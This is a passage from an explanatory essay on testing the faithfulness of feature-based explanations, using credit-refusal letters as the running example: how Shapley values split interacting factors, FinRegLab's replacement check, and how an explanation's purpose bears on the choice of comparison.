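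The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method divides the joint effect equally, so credit history and use of credit get 2 each, and a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for use of credit, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

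Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions, and they leave for future work whether the procedure's ways of judging and combining comparisons are justified.

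FinRegLab describes a check that would at least reveal the first problem. The lender replaces all the values behind a stated reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and confirms that the score improves. It then does the same for reasons it didn't state. If one of those replacements improves the score more, the stated reasons may have left out something important.

### Extending the scheme to missing features and foils

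Shanklin and colleagues analyse only explanations that score or select features of the input, though they suggest that a similar analysis might cover other kinds. To test a reason that cites a missing feature, the tester would have to make comparisons by adding that feature instead of removing a present one, and would have to specify the added feature's wording or amount.

The insertion test fits their scheme if half the comparisons add the missing feature and half add matched controls. The tester treats a fall in the model's score as evidence for the explanation if the missing feature was added, and as evidence against it if a control was added. Averaging these judgements gives half the insertion effect, or 0.16 for chills in the earlier example.

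The scheme's score concerns only the model's answer. To test contrastive reasons, the tester would have to replace that score with the answer's lead over the foil, and justify the choice of foil. For a loan refusal, the foil is obviously approval, but many different profiles would have led to approval, so naming the foil still doesn't determine which profile to compare the applicant's with.

The scheme would still exclude searches for the smallest addition that changes an answer, because it doesn't allow the tester to choose comparisons by looking at the model's responses. It also covers only changes to the input, so it would need further extension to test whether a network's hidden states registered a feature's absence.

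### Purpose or computation?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's purpose should help determine how to test it. Someone could object that faithfulness concerns only what the model computed, so being useful doesn't make a reason more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's insistence on keeping human judgements of quality out of the measurement supports this objection. A lender free to choose the comparison might also choose the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons.

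The computation alone doesn't determine which comparison to use. The scoring system in the example adds four numbers and checks whether the total reaches 180. It uses neither the average applicant nor the barely approved one. The pass mark is part of the computation, which is some reason to compare with an applicant who scored near it, but many combinations of points add up to 180, so that still leaves many possible comparisons.

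Knowing an explanation's purpose doesn't always settle which comparison to use either. Refusal letters are meant to discourage discrimination, help people correct errors and show them how to improve their chances. A letter should name whatever the lender relied on most to discourage discrimination, but the entries whose correction would matter most to help with errors. The example of interacting factors shows that these can differ. A useful purpose also doesn't justify leaving out a true reason. FinRegLab notes that a lender must disclose a past bankruptcy if it was a principal reason for the refusal, even though the applicant can't remove it.

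The most defensible position is that the letter's purpose should guide the choice of comparison, and that the model's behaviour then determines which reasons are true. If the comparison is with the average applicant, credit history accounts for 35 points regardless of the letter's purpose. Lenders should fix the comparison before they see the reasons it produces, so that they can't choose a convenient answer, and should state it in the letter. Regulation B doesn't require them to state it. Two lenders using the same scoring system could therefore give the applicant in the example different main reasons that are both true.
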